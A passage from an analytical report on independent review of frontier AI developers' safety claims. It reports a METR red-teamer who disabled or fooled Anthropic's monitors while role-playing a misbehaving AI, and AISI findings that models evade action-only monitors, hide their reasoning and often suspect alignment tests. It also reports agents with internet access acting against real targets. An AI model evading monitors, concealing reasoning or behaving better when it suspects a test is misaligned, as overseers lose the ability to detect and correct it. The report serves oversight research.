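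The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak says that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's finding and Korbak's account could both be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling a reviewer something important. People who have not seen the messages cannot tell how serious any breach was. Either way, other staff may now say less to reviewers, particularly if they do not know exactly what the rules allow.

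A developer could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which employees may speak to the reviewer and what they may share. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither promise clearly covers someone who gives confidential material to an outside reviewer.

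### Testing a model that suspects a test

Independent testers can produce their own evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). But monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

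That reassurance depends on models writing down their plans where a monitor can read them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

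Models may also recognise that someone is testing them, and could behave differently as a result. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not show that the results were wrong, because the model may have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

The effect on a test depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 0.04% of them:

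0.04 × 1% = 0.04%

If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, it will misbehave equally rarely there, and the test gives the right answer. If it is suspicious in only 5% of ordinary use, the true rate is much higher:

0.95 × 1% = 0.95%

The test would then understate the problem about 24-fold. Testers could limit their analysis to the cases in which the model seemed unsuspecting, but 1,000 tests would produce just 40 of these. There would be about a two-thirds chance that none of the 40 showed misbehaviour (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The model might also have suspicions that it does not write down.

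In its August report, Anthropic argued that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments. thezvi replied that test awareness undermines them most when a model is dangerous, because such a model has the strongest reason to behave well during a test.

Records of ordinary use can help, because they show what a model does when nobody has set up a test. But they contain customers' private data and company secrets, and the developer controls them. Testers could also make tests more realistic, for example by giving a model real tools and internet access. This can be dangerous. In AISI's July test, agents with internet access acted against real targets.

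### Access, independence, competence and standards

A favourable review is good evidence of safety only if the reviewer would probably have found and published any serious flaw. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of seeing the evidence of a flaw, an 80% chance of recognising it, and then a 90% chance of being free to publish it. The public would hear about the flaw 36% of the time:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

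Increasing the chance of seeing the evidence to 90% would raise the total to 65%, while removing every restriction on publication would raise it only to 40%. These figures are invented, but poor access also seems to have been the larger problem in METR's review. Anthropic did not use its veto, but METR never saw the conversations that changed the survey result.

Independence matters more when a reviewer's income depends on the verdict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory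 met the limit, and their factories polluted less. Regulators could assign and pay AI reviewers in the same way. Rechecking their work would be harder, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe as directly as a factory's pollution.

No single organisation is likely to have all the necessary expertise. METR lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity, so it did not deeply investigate whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields. Anthropic's policy lets it divide a Risk Report among several specialists, as long as at least one reads each section. That makes better use of their knowledge, but nobody outside the company would have to read the whole report. Specialists who each read one section could miss a connection between risks, as happened with the separate assessments at North Hyde.

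Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as passing. Anthropic's February claim passes if the reviewer only has to believe the conclusion, and fails if the report's own evidence must establish it. METR states both judgements clearly, but a company could quote only the favourable one. Standards for internal controls, such as those due in January, can specify which safeguards a developer must have, but they do not settle how much evidence a developer needs before it can call a risk "very low".
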